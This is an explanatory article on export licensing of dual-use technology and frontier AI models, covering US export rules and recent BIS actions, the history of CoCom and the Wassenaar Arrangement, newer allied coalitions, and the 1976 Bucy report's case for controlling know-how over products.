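# Export licensing of sensitive technology and frontier AI models to foreign partners

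## What export licensing is and how it applies to AI models

Export licensing is the system by which a government requires firms to get permission, called an export licence, before they send certain goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers. Western governments used it through the Cold War to keep computers and machine tools from the Soviet bloc, and since October 2022 the United States has used it to limit China's supply of chips for training and running AI models. It is less clear whether licensing can control the models themselves. A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. But a company can also let a foreign customer use a model for years while keeping the weights on its own servers. Most of the relevant law and terminology is American.

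The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of items that have both civilian and military uses. It does so under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Other statutes cover arms and nuclear materials (Fergusson and Kerr, *The U.S. Export Control System*, 2021). ECRA permits controls only after full consideration of their effect on the American economy. Its purposes include keeping the US military ahead of others and making it easier for US forces to work with those of NATO and other close allies, so the statute is meant to support sharing technology with allies as well as withholding it from rivals.

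Since late September 2026, US federal agencies have used "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "AI" in official texts, on President Trump's orders. According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order changes no statute, and SI for now has the legal meaning that AI had. The "advanced SI semiconductors" in a recent BIS rule are AI chips.

### The basic terms

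In US export law, an "item" is a commodity, software or technology, and "technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A dual-use item has both civilian uses and military, terrorist, law-enforcement or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses. A capable general-purpose AI model seems to meet this definition easily, but so do ordinary goods such as lorries, and the definition alone would cover a large share of trade. Governments therefore draw up control lists, such as the US Commerce Control List, that name the items that need watching and set technical thresholds for them. Items that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but not on the US list are classified as EAR99, and most of them can be exported without a licence.

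BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, defines an export as sending an item out of the United States by any means, including over a network. A re-export is sending an item that is still subject to US rules from one foreign country to another. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a re-export case against Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. After the US government restricted one of its customers, the company moved the assembly and testing of partly American-made machines to South Korea. BIS held that the machines were still subject to US rules and alleged that the company had re-exported them without a license. The company agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million.

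US export rules can also apply to goods made abroad. A foreign product comes under the EAR if controlled US parts make up more than a set share of its value (25 per cent for most destinations, 10 per cent for a few), and in some cases if it was made with American equipment. Bosch, the German engineering company, paid a penalty of about $36 million in 2026 because two of its German subsidiaries had used such equipment and the resulting sensors and software went to the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates. A foreign partner that accepts American technology may therefore be subject to US rules on its own later sales.

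An in-country transfer is a change, within one foreign country, in who finally uses an item (the end user) or what they use it for (the end use). The item does not have to move. Under a rule that BIS issued in November 2026, a data centre that already owns American AI chips makes a transfer when it starts renting a large amount of their computing power to a Chinese company. BIS reasons that the use of the chips has then changed from a permitted one to a prohibited one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this makes the data centre's operator liable even if it had no part in importing the chips.

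The end user named on export paperwork is sometimes an alias for a restricted party. Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software, supplied a customer called Central South CAD Center, which BIS identified as an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology. The university was on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign parties that exporters need special licences to supply. Cadence pleaded guilty, and its penalties and forfeitures totalled $140 million.

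A deemed export occurs when a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country. Although nothing crosses a border, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. The rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status, such as refugees.

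### Needing a licence and getting one

Under export control law, whether an exporter needs a licence is a separate question from whether the government will grant one. News coverage often confuses the two.

Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use, and any one of these can be enough to require one. For example, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), before November 2026 an exporter needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries. It also needed one to send them anywhere in the world if the recipient had its headquarters, or its ultimate parent company, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A chip going to Singapore might therefore need no licence if the buyer was a local bank, but need one if the buyer's ultimate parent company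 was in China.

The EAR state explicitly that being subject to them does not by itself create a licence requirement. They also exclude most published software and information. On that wording, an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, would generally need no licence. In January 2025, BIS added an entry for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models to the control list as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide scheme that it never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the November 2026 rule removed the entry. A licence requirement for weights must now have another basis, such as the identity of the end user. BIS can also impose a requirement on a single company through an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that it needs a licence for named items or customers. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that BIS is using such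 letters more often. The chip designer Nvidia received some in 2025 about its sales to China.

BIS publishes a review policy for each kind of licence application, which gives applicants a fair idea of their chances. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason against it. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant can show a reason in favour. Under case-by-case review, they start from neither position. Since September 2025, for example, BIS has presumed approval for certain exports to Syria that serve telecommunications, water supply and other civil needs, while it reviews dual-use exports there case by case.

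A government can change how it reviews licence applications without changing which exports need a licence. In January 2026, BIS moved some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exporters who met conditions on security, testing and production. The chips still needed a licence, but these exporters had a better chance of getting one. A licence exception, by contrast, leaves the requirement in the regulations but lets an exporter who meets the exception's terms ship without applying.

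### Four ways a model reaches a foreign partner

The simplest way to give a foreign partner access to a model is to hand over a copy of the weights. The recipient then needs only computing power to run the model. It can also train the model further, remove its safeguards and make more copies, and the supplier will not see any of this. The supplier cannot take the model back either. A contract may require the recipient to delete the weights, but it is hard to prove that no copies remain. Publishing an open-weight model gives the same control to anyone who downloads it.

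A supplier may instead run the weights in a data centre abroad, on servers that it, a cloud company or the partner operates. Partners may want this for reasons such as faster responses or a legal duty to keep data at home. If only the supplier can decrypt the weights, the partner has the building, the machines and the model's answers, but not usable weights. Under the EAR, sending or storing unclassified software abroad does not count as an export if the software stays encrypted from end to end and nobody deliberately stores it in a D:5 country. A backup copy of the weights could meet that condition, but a working copy is less likely to, because a server ordinarily has to decrypt weights to compute with them. The supplier can wipe the servers and withdraw the keys as long as the people who control the site cooperate. If an insider or the host government copies the decrypted weights, the supplier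 has no more control over that copy than if it had given the weights away.

Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers and the customer sends requests over a network. The provider can end access at once by closing the customer's account, and it can also cut off access on a very large scale. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two of its Claude models worldwide after a Commerce Department order to keep foreign nationals from using them. A customer that loses access still keeps the answers it has saved, including any software the model wrote for it, and what it learned about weak points in its network.

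Distillation is training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. It lets a customer with hosted access reproduce some of those abilities without having the weights, and the copy still works after the provider closes the account.

Hosted access to a model differs from remote access to chips, which is the subject of the November 2026 rule. A customer who rents chips in somebody else's data centre can train or run its own model on them, while a customer of a hosted model gets answers from a model that somebody else has built.

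Work by foreign staff is the least visible of the four. A foreign researcher joins the company, or a partner sends engineers to a joint project, and they learn how the company builds its models. Under the law, letting someone look at source code can count as releasing it, and so can a conversation. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for the university's own researchers, adds demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits. The deemed-export rule covers source code and technology but not object code, the compiled form that a machine executes, so letting a foreign colleague run a finished program is treated differently. Fundamental research is also exempt. BIS's *Deemed Exports* describes it as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, so a university project may be exempt when the same project inside a company would not be. In all these cases the recipient gains knowledge,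 which the company cannot take back by closing the person's accounts or collecting the laptop. Someone who understands a training method may be able to repeat it elsewhere.

### Allies, states in between and rivals

A partner is any foreign government, company or institution, allied or not, to which a supplier is considering giving sensitive technology. A rival bloc is the state or group of states that the exporting government fears would turn the technology against it, together with the companies based there. Under the Cold War controls, the rival bloc was the communist countries. For AI chips, it is now in effect Country Group D:5 and Macau, and China is the most important country in it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls since 2022 as a halting but steady effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies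 can obtain for frontier models. The group's membership can change. BIS removed Cambodia in February 2026, after the State Department had lifted the arms embargo on the country.

An ally usually has its own export controls and shares at least some of the exporter's fears. The EAR place friendly countries in groups with lighter rules. A foreign company that lawfully holds US technology may share it with a regular employee who is a national only of a Group A:5 country without asking BIS again, as long as the sharing takes place in a Group A:5 country or the United States. Group A:5 consists mostly of close US allies. Israel, though friendly, is outside the groups whose chip designers can qualify as "authorized" under the November 2026 rule, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli firms that don't already have BIS's approval. The exporter's main worry with an ally is that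 the ally's firms will resell the technology or fail to protect it.

Many states trade with both sides and intend to continue. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, lists five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Diversion means that licensed goods or their benefits reach a user the licence does not allow. BIS cites this risk as its reason and makes no claim about the countries' loyalties. Advanced chips now need a licence to go to these countries, unless the recipient is an American company or has an American ultimate parent, and the supplier files reports. The exception suggests that BIS is more concerned about who receives the chips than about which country they go to. The United Arab Emirates has a separate arrangement, under which only certain preapproved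 entities can receive chips without a licence.

Customers in the rival state face the strictest rules, but not a complete ban. The November rule lets overseas data centres serve Chinese online shops and social media companies if the computing power is used only to rank and recommend products or content and the exporter reports the arrangement. The rules also apply to a company wherever it operates, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Thailand counts as Chinese when it buys advanced chips. A single sale can therefore involve two kinds of recipient, as when a Malaysian data centre buys chips and rents most of them to a Shanghai company.

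Western states set up a committee, CoCom, in 1949 to coordinate their export controls on communist countries. CoCom ended in 1994, and a looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996. Congress passed ECRA in 2018. BIS issued its first broad controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022 and published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Claude models and lifted the restriction the same month. The BIS rule on remote access to chips takes effect on 19 November 2026.

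## Agreeing on controls with allies: CoCom and its successors

A government gains little by controlling an export if its allies sell the same item. During the Cold War, Western governments dealt with this problem through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris and reviewed its members' sales to communist countries. Analysts who want allies to control technology exports to China together still look to CoCom as a model.

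### How CoCom worked

CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its founders probably never wrote their agreement down, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Members agreed to follow licensing rules that all of them had accepted, but no law obliged them to comply or even to attend. West German officials told the Office that CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, because other members, notably France, would refuse to acknowledge it in public.

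CoCom began work in January 1950 with the United States, Britain, France, Italy and the Benelux countries. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, and Portugal, Japan, Greece and Turkey by 1953. Spain and Australia joined much later, bringing the total to 17. Sweden and Switzerland, which made some of the controlled goods, stayed out as neutrals but cooperated informally and somewhat unpredictably.

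Members kept three lists. The munitions list covered military goods, and the atomic energy list covered fissile materials, reactors and their parts. Neither caused much argument. Most of the committee's work concerned the industrial list of dual-use items, which had three grades. Members agreed not to sell items in the top grade, such as advanced computers, without the committee's permission. They could sell items in the middle grade up to a set quantity. They could sell the rest if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

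In 1978 CoCom's members wrote down what made a dual-use item strategic. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), it had to be unique technology that would significantly help an adversary's forces, or something the communist countries lacked so badly that they could not close the gap within a reasonable time in a war. Every few years, governments proposed additions and deletions, responded to one another's proposals and agreed on a new list. The lists changed with the politics of the time. By one estimate, the embargo covered 86 items in November 1949, 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and 118 in July 1958. The number then stayed near 150 from the mid-1960s to 1976. These counts are only a rough guide to strictness, because members could also loosen controls on an item by raising its technical threshold.

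CoCom could make a decision only if no member objected. This rule applied to the lists, individual sales and the choice of target countries, so a single government could keep an item off the list or block its removal. Each government wrote the controls into its own law, issued its own licences and prosecuted its own firms, and the committee could not punish anyone. A member that failed to win approval could still go ahead by declaring a national interest, but a State Department official estimated that governments had done this only about 12 times in 30 years. More often, governments kept awkward sales away from the committee. Britain, for example, first raised its plan to sell Harrier jets to China directly with allied leaders.

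### One request through the committee

A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item for civilian use needed an exception for each sale. It applied to its own government, which sent the request to Paris if it supported the sale. Delegates met there every week, while member governments reviewed the product, the buyer, the intended use and whether the buyer could get the item elsewhere. In Washington, a working group from the State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and Treasury departments reviewed requests with advice from the CIA, and two higher committees handled disagreements. CoCom's rules allowed 18 days for an answer, then two more weeks, then weekly extensions if the requesting government was willing to wait.

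*Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) uses diplomatic archives to reconstruct a case that took far longer. In February 1974 the French subsidiary of Control Data Corporation (CDC), an American computer maker, joined a French oil firm to offer China a Cyber computer for processing seismic data from offshore oil exploration. CDC's Canadian subsidiary competed for the same order. The French group won the $6.7 million contract after six months. The sale needed an American licence as well as CoCom's consent, and CDC France applied for the licence through its American parent in May 1975.

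US officials left the application pending. That September they rejected an application from Burroughs, another American firm, to sell China an equally sophisticated machine with many possible uses. CDC's Cyber 172 had one declared use, but China would not accept on-site inspections, and the French government was pressing for an answer. In May 1976 CDC offered to station a technician at the site for 18 months. The Chinese buyer agreed in principle but did not promise the technician unrestricted access to the computer. On 20 October 1976 the Commerce Department approved the licence, and the American delegate in Paris withdrew the objection to the French request. CDC delivered the computer in September 1979, about five years after the contract.

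Few requests ended in an outright refusal. The Office of Technology Assessment gives these figures for the mid-1970s:

| Year | Cases considered | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 |

CoCom refused about 2 per cent of the cases. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 refusals of 1977, while none of the requests counted as refused in these four years was American. The committee was probably stricter than the refusal rate suggests, because firms avoided applications they expected to lose and governments withdrew doubtful ones. In 1976 the withdrawn requests were worth $187 million, more than the $162 million approved. Firms could also lose sales because of delays. When the US General Accounting Office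 examined 76 requests from 1977, it found that the United States reserved its opinion more often and for longer than other members, and that some American officials did not know CoCom had deadlines.

The United States was also the largest applicant, with about 42 per cent of the requests in the table. By 1985 its share had reached 70 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Red Tape Snarls High-Tech Trade*. American firms led the world in computers, which accounted for more than half the value of approved exceptions from 1974 to 1977, so the embargo restricted their best products most often.

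### China, from stricter rules to easier ones

During the Korean War, CoCom's members set up a separate China Committee and embargoed more goods for China than for the Soviet Union, a gap diplomats called the "China differential". It widened in 1954, when CoCom shortened the Soviet list but not China's. The allies then used exceptions to get round the stricter China embargo. Kalijarvi (1957) told the US Secretary of State in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs* that requests to ship embargoed goods to China had risen from $3 million in 1954 to more than $79 million in 1956. Kalijarvi warned that the issue might divide the United States from Britain and France, and recommended letting American negotiators offer looser controls on China in return for somewhat tighter ones on the Soviet bloc.

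The CIA recorded that on 7 May 1957 France proposed ending the differential, the stricter controls on exports to China than to Russia, within a year. The United States replied with a plan to free many items but still treat the two countries differently. British ministers thought it farcical to ban sales to China of goods that could go to Russia. The press report *Trade With China* quotes a Foreign Office minister telling the House of Commons, "We are not going to fritter about with this problem." On 30 May the Foreign Secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, announced that Britain would apply the same lists to both countries. The break was limited. According to Hansard (1957), the record of parliamentary debates, Lloyd promised to keep cooperating in the committee, and goods under embargo for both countries stayed under embargo. Lloyd also expected most other members to follow, and the differential ended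 that year. An editor's note to Macmillan's *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower* (1957) records that Eisenhower conceded at a news conference on 5 June that there was not much advantage in the United States keeping the differential. The United States nevertheless kept its own total embargo on China until 1971.

In the late 1960s CoCom again controlled exports to China more strictly than exports to the Soviet Union, this time for 42 items and with Chinese nuclear tests in mind. By then Japan and the Western Europeans were competing for Chinese orders, and President Nixon wanted better relations with Beijing. By March 1975 the members had removed everything except computers from the special list. American policy in those years was to treat China and the Soviet Union equally, but that changed in 1979, as relations with Moscow worsened and Washington and Beijing established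 diplomatic relations. That February the State Department asked allies to raise sensitive sales to China with Washington privately and to avoid discussing special arrangements for China in CoCom. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December, the United States persuaded the other members to allow no more exceptions for the Soviet Union, and in March 1980 it proposed that they favour China. West German officials had warned a year earlier that CoCom might disintegrate if it treated one communist country better than the others, but it survived.

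In 1982 the United States and Japan agreed to approve sales to China of two mainframes that, according to Gong, were powerful enough to help nuclear development. *United States Policy Regarding Technology Transfer to the People's Republic of China* describes how the Reagan administration raised the permitted level again in November 1983. Applications then overwhelmed CoCom. Of the 877 American requests pending in early 1985, 807 were for China, and one US export specialist complained that the committee could no longer concentrate on the Soviet bloc. CoCom responded with the "China Green Line", which raised the technical thresholds below which sales to China needed no collective review. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Transfer to China* (1987) cautioned that China might become a constructive partner or take a different course.

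The House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*, a congressional inquiry of the late 1990s, reports that CoCom's members stopped making further concessions specifically for China after the Chinese army suppressed the protests around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, but the Green Line remained in place. FCO (1992), a British file, still lists its benefits and discusses an American proposal to end China's advantage by giving the former Soviet republics better terms. China had received easier treatment as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, which no longer existed. New terms could affect only future sales, since the mainframes that members had already approved were in China.

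### Disputes over lists, trade and enforcement

At each review the United States asked for more controls than its partners wanted. It also kept extra controls of its own. A 1984 press report, *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*, put the American list at a third longer than CoCom's. For the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987), a panel interviewed officials and executives in Europe and Asia and found that many CoCom members thought the common list was far longer than they could enforce. Because removing an item required unanimous agreement, a single government could make the others keep a control they no longer believed in, and some then enforced it carelessly. The panel wanted to keep the unanimity rule for adding items but drop it for removing them.

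European governments and Japan cared more about trade. The officials whom the Office of Technology Assessment interviewed in Bonn and Paris in 1979 did not question the embargo on weapons, but they objected to limits on dual-use goods, which they thought the Soviet Union would buy elsewhere anyway. French officials suspected that members vetoed rivals' sales until their own firms had caught up. They also complained that American re-export licences let Washington hold up French products containing American parts. The 1987 panel looked for evidence that the United States had used the exceptions process to help its own firms unfairly, and found none. The suspicion still did harm, and smaller members added to it by asking their own companies to assess foreign competitors' applications, because they lacked technical staff.

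In 1978, CoCom members disagreed over which country should request approval for an IBM sale. The United States had asked the committee to approve a computer for a Chinese factory. Japan objected that IBM Japan had assembled the machine from parts made mainly outside the United States, so Japan should make the request. West Germany agreed with Japan. The United States withdrew its request, Japan submitted one, and the committee approved it.

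Enforcement varied widely among CoCom members. Few checked buyers in other Western countries before or after a sale, and most had no formal list of known diverters. The panel judged exports to third countries the system's greatest weakness. The sale of Toshiba and Kongsberg milling equipment to the Soviet Union later showed that firms in CoCom countries could also evade the controls. The United States tried to compensate for its partners' weak enforcement by controlling re-exports itself, but foreign firms often ignored the requirement, and several allies passed laws to block it. The panel doubted that Washington could stop diversions from a distance if the host government would not stop them itself.

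### Pressure, persuasion or bargain

One reason the allies accepted controls that reduced their trade was American money. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe nearly $6.3 billion in aid, while the region's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. The Office of Technology Assessment concludes that this leverage created CoCom and held it together in its early years. In the Battle Act, Congress also threatened to cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc, but no president ever did so. When an ally wanted to make such a sale, American delegates could agree to an exception in CoCom, and the president could then cite that exception to justify continuing aid.

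American aid explains allied cooperation less well after 1955, when aid had fallen to $2 billion and East-West trade was worth more. In 1962 the United States persuaded NATO to stop sales of large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline. It had enough influence over the West German government to make German companies cancel signed contracts, but Britain ignored the embargo, which delayed the pipeline by only a year. CoCom still outlasted American aid by decades, even though no law prevented members from leaving.

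The 1987 panel wrote that the United States had led by "persuasion and pressure", and gave most weight to the allies' shared belief that Western technology strengthened the Soviet military. Members quarrelled over the length of the list and the means of control, but nobody in the alliance seriously disputed that belief. The panel held that pressure beyond this consensus did more harm than good, and cited the 1982 American embargo on equipment for a Siberian gas pipeline as an example.

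Gong's archives suggest that CoCom's members bargained continually. They undercut one another to win sales in China but needed one another's votes in CoCom, so they traded approvals and relaxed the rules together. As early as 1969 the State Department argued for lowering American controls on China to CoCom's level, partly to placate Japan and Britain. In 1985 the members ended a ten-year dispute by removing controls on less advanced computers and tightening controls elsewhere. Some members also used the control list for their own purposes. Japan, for example, could cite it when it did not want to sell something to China or the Soviet Union.

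Bargaining fits most of the record after the mid-1950s, since the United States repeatedly made concessions and its partners stayed in CoCom. But these governments already agreed on which countries to target and were bargaining over how extensive the controls should be.

### The end of CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

That agreement broke down after 1989. The National Academies found that West Europeans no longer believed in a Warsaw Pact invasion, and that Germany in particular now saw the East as a market. In June 1990 CoCom dropped 30 items from the industrial list, loosened 12 more and began to write a shorter "core list". It removed Hungary from the target countries in 1992. The Clinton administration then proposed to replace CoCom with a common system that would include Russia and concentrate on states such as Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Libya. The members agreed, and CoCom closed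 on 31 March 1994.

Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, took effect in September 1996 with 33 members, including Russia. It kept much of CoCom's list, but members do not vote on each other's sales. Each decides for itself whether to license a sale, a principle called national discretion. Members report their licences and denials twice a year. If one has refused to sell a sensitive item to a buyer, the others are supposed to consult it before selling that buyer the same item, but they may then go ahead. The members never wrote down which countries they were worried about. According to the House Select Committee, Roger Majak, a senior US Commerce Department official, said that they had a verbal understanding covering the four states above but not China. Majak also called the members' use of the controls "very uneven and in many respects unsatisfactory".

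Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement change its common list by consensus, and Russia has been a member from the start. Including Russia made sense when Western governments hoped to bring Moscow into the system. Now a government under Western export controls can block any new entry, including one for AI chips or model weights. Even if Russia agreed to an entry, members would only have to control the item in their own way, and none would have a say over another member's sales.

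### Coalitions since 2022

Western governments have since coordinated controls outside Wassenaar. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, more than 30 of them imposed broadly similar controls on exports to Russia, each under its own law. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. In 2023, Japan and the Netherlands, which make equipment that Chinese factories cannot easily replace, began requiring licences to export some of it. These countries coordinate by negotiation, with no committee to hear exception requests and no vote on each other's licences.

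The broadest new grouping is Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in December 2025 on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven original signatories to its declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories. The European Union, like Taiwan, had earlier been only a guest, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. It joined in June 2026, when the European Commission signed on its behalf (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). A separate statement on expanding access to AI had 35 signatories by August.

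Pax Silica has more members than CoCom ever had, but they have agreed to much less. The declaration is a framework for supply chains, investment and economic security, with no common embargo list and no vote on members' sales. Washington asks its partners to coordinate export controls, and critics say it exempts itself. CEPA's *Pax Silica*, an analysis from another Washington think tank, cites the American decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China for a 25 per cent fee. It quotes Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security: "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." Europeans made much the same complaint about American exception requests in the 1970s, though they could at least object in Paris before the sale.

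Membership is no proof of trust either. BIS counts Singapore, one of the seven founders, among the countries with a raised risk of diversion.

### Could there be a CoCom for AI?

The Heritage Foundation's *Export Controls and the Hard Case of China* attributes much of CoCom's success to its members' shared view that the Soviet Union was hostile. Today's allies share some of Washington's fears about China but give them less weight against trade than Washington does. Acting on those fears also costs more than it did in CoCom's time. The Soviet bloc had little to sell that the West wanted, which limited what it could buy even where controls did not. China is one of the largest trading partners of nearly every country that a new committee would need.

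Control over supply has survived better, at least for hardware. A few allied countries still control essential steps in chip-making, above all the Netherlands in lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. The allies have less control over models, because their main rival, China, makes its own and gives some of them away. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises British and American government tests of its hacking abilities. In a simulated company network with 32 steps to a full break-in, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. An allied committee could withhold that extra capability from China for a time, but it could not restrict capable models in general as CoCom once restricted large computers.

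The United States no longer finances its allies' recovery, but it has leverage over them because it controls much of the AI they use. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, without consulting allies, required licences for foreign access to two Claude models, and users in allied countries lost access overnight. In response, Woodward and Rogoyski urge other countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models in reserve in case a guarantee fails. A committee that offered such guarantees would resemble the 1987 panel's proposal for CoCom, which combined common controls on exports to the rival with far freer trade among the countries applying them. The United States would have to give up some of its power to cut off allies, but in return it could ask them to screen customers and protect weights to a common standard. This seems the most promising basis for a bargain, since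 threats alone would encourage allies to look for other suppliers.

CoCom's method of voting on each sale would transfer poorly to frontier AI models. The Cyber 172 sale took two years to get from contract to approval, and several generations of AI models could be released and replaced in that time. A provider of hosted access may also take on thousands of foreign customers in a day, with no shipment for customs officers to inspect. CoCom's members already had trouble controlling know-how. In 1979 several said that their laws gave them no power to control it apart from the equipment. It is also unclear whether Washington would accept a vote. American companies make most of the leading models outside China, so allies would gain a veto over American sales while submitting few requests of their own.

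The committee could instead agree on classes of customer and standards of security, and leave individual cases to national officials. French officials wanted CoCom to work this way in 1979. Wassenaar tried something close to it, but its members applied the common list so unevenly that a seller in one country could often do what another country forbade. An AI version would at least have to require members to follow a partner's refusal, where Wassenaar only asks them to consult, and it would have to exclude the rival and its allies. It should also adopt the 1987 panel's advice on removals, because a threshold for AI models can go out of date within months, and under CoCom's rule a single member could keep it in force for years.

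## Choosing what to control

Once governments agree to keep certain technology from a rival, they have to decide which items to control. CoCom's members argued mainly about products, above all computers. In 1976 an advisory panel to the Pentagon concluded that products were the wrong priority.

### The Bucy report

The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) became known as the Bucy report after the panel's chairman, J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chip maker Texas Instruments. It drew on four groups of specialists from industry and government, who studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. All four groups considered design and manufacturing know-how far more important to control than finished products. A country that learns to make engines, instead of just buying one, can produce more of them and improve the design. The panel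 also stressed that a supplier cannot take know-how back once it has released it.

The panel thought that buyers rarely learned current manufacturing methods by taking a product apart. Officials could therefore judge a product by what it would do for the buyer, and let most products go. The panel wanted strict control of three kinds of export:

- full sets of design and manufacturing information, especially with teaching
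- "keystone" equipment, such as the one specialised machine that completes a production line
- products that come with advanced instruction in operating or maintaining them

It also ranked 17 ways in which technology moves between countries. Factories that the supplier builds and hands over in working order came first, and trade exhibits came last. Buyers gained more when the supplier taught them more. A licence with extensive teaching ranked near the top and a licence for a patent alone ranked near the bottom, so the legal form of a deal was a poor guide to its importance.

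The ranking rests on the members' experience, and the panel itself called it arbitrary. Many members worked for firms that would profit from freer product sales. Still, the four groups agreed closely despite coming from very different industries. Congress took up the idea in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which required the Defense Department to list militarily critical technologies. That list grew to hundreds of pages, although the panel had complained that the existing control list was too long.

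### What counts as know-how in AI

Model weights fall between finished products and know-how in the panel's scheme. As with a finished product, the recipient can use the model's abilities at once but does not learn how to train a better one. But the supplier cannot recover the weights, and the recipient can copy them at almost no cost, as with know-how.

Training methods are closer to what the panel meant. They include how to select data, how to keep thousands of chips working on one run for months, and which promising ideas failed. Companies keep much of this unpublished, but their staff know it and can take it elsewhere. The panel already worried about American consultants who worked in communist countries and about citizens of those countries who trained at American laboratories. It noted that these people might not know that export law applied to them.

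In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a control for AI models that covered only their weights. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the AI Diffusion Rule, argues that a model's design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, but a rival that had them would still need the weights, or thousands of advanced chips to train its own. It also says that unpublished advances in algorithms let closed developers build more capable models with the same computing power, which is a reason to protect methods too. The control did not require a licence to release weights to foreign employees of companies based in the United States or a group of close partner countries.

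Weights are easier to control than methods. An official can define a file of weights and require a licence to send it abroad, while a control on methods would apply to conversations among researchers, many of whom are foreign nationals. But weights lose value as newer models appear, and someone who knows how to train models can keep producing new ones. A control on weights alone probably protects a lead for one or two generations of models.

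The panel's advice on timing is also relevant to AI. The panel wanted to refuse technology that would be a leap for the recipient, and to be more flexible where both countries were advancing along the same path. In the second case, the gap would narrow anyway, and controls could only delay this. Chinese developers already train capable models, so most transfers to them would fall into the second case. But an unpublished training method that cut costs tenfold could still be a leap.

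### Foreign availability

A control achieves little if other suppliers sell the same item, as GAO's *Export Controls*, a 1979 report by Congress's auditors, warned. US regulations include a test for this, called foreign availability. An item meets the test if the target country can actually get a comparable one from a non-American source, in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. The US government may then remove the control, or keep it while trying to persuade the other supplier's government to adopt the same one.

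In 1989 the Commerce Department used this test to lift export controls on desktop computers comparable to IBM's PC AT, despite the Pentagon's objections. Manufacturers outside CoCom were by then making similar machines.

The quantity part of the test is easier to meet for model weights than it was for computers, because one published copy can supply a whole country. Comparable quality is harder to establish, because one model can match another at translation and be much worse at breaking into networks. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, for example, does worse than the leading American models in hacking tests. Whether it counts as a substitute depends on which ability the government wants to withhold.

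### The computer limits of the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States controlled computer exports by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials calculated the figure from a machine's design and adjusted it for the length of the numbers the machine handled, so an operation on 64-bit numbers counted in full and one on 32-bit numbers counted as two-thirds. The present measure for AI chips, total processing performance (TPP), also combines speed with bit length.

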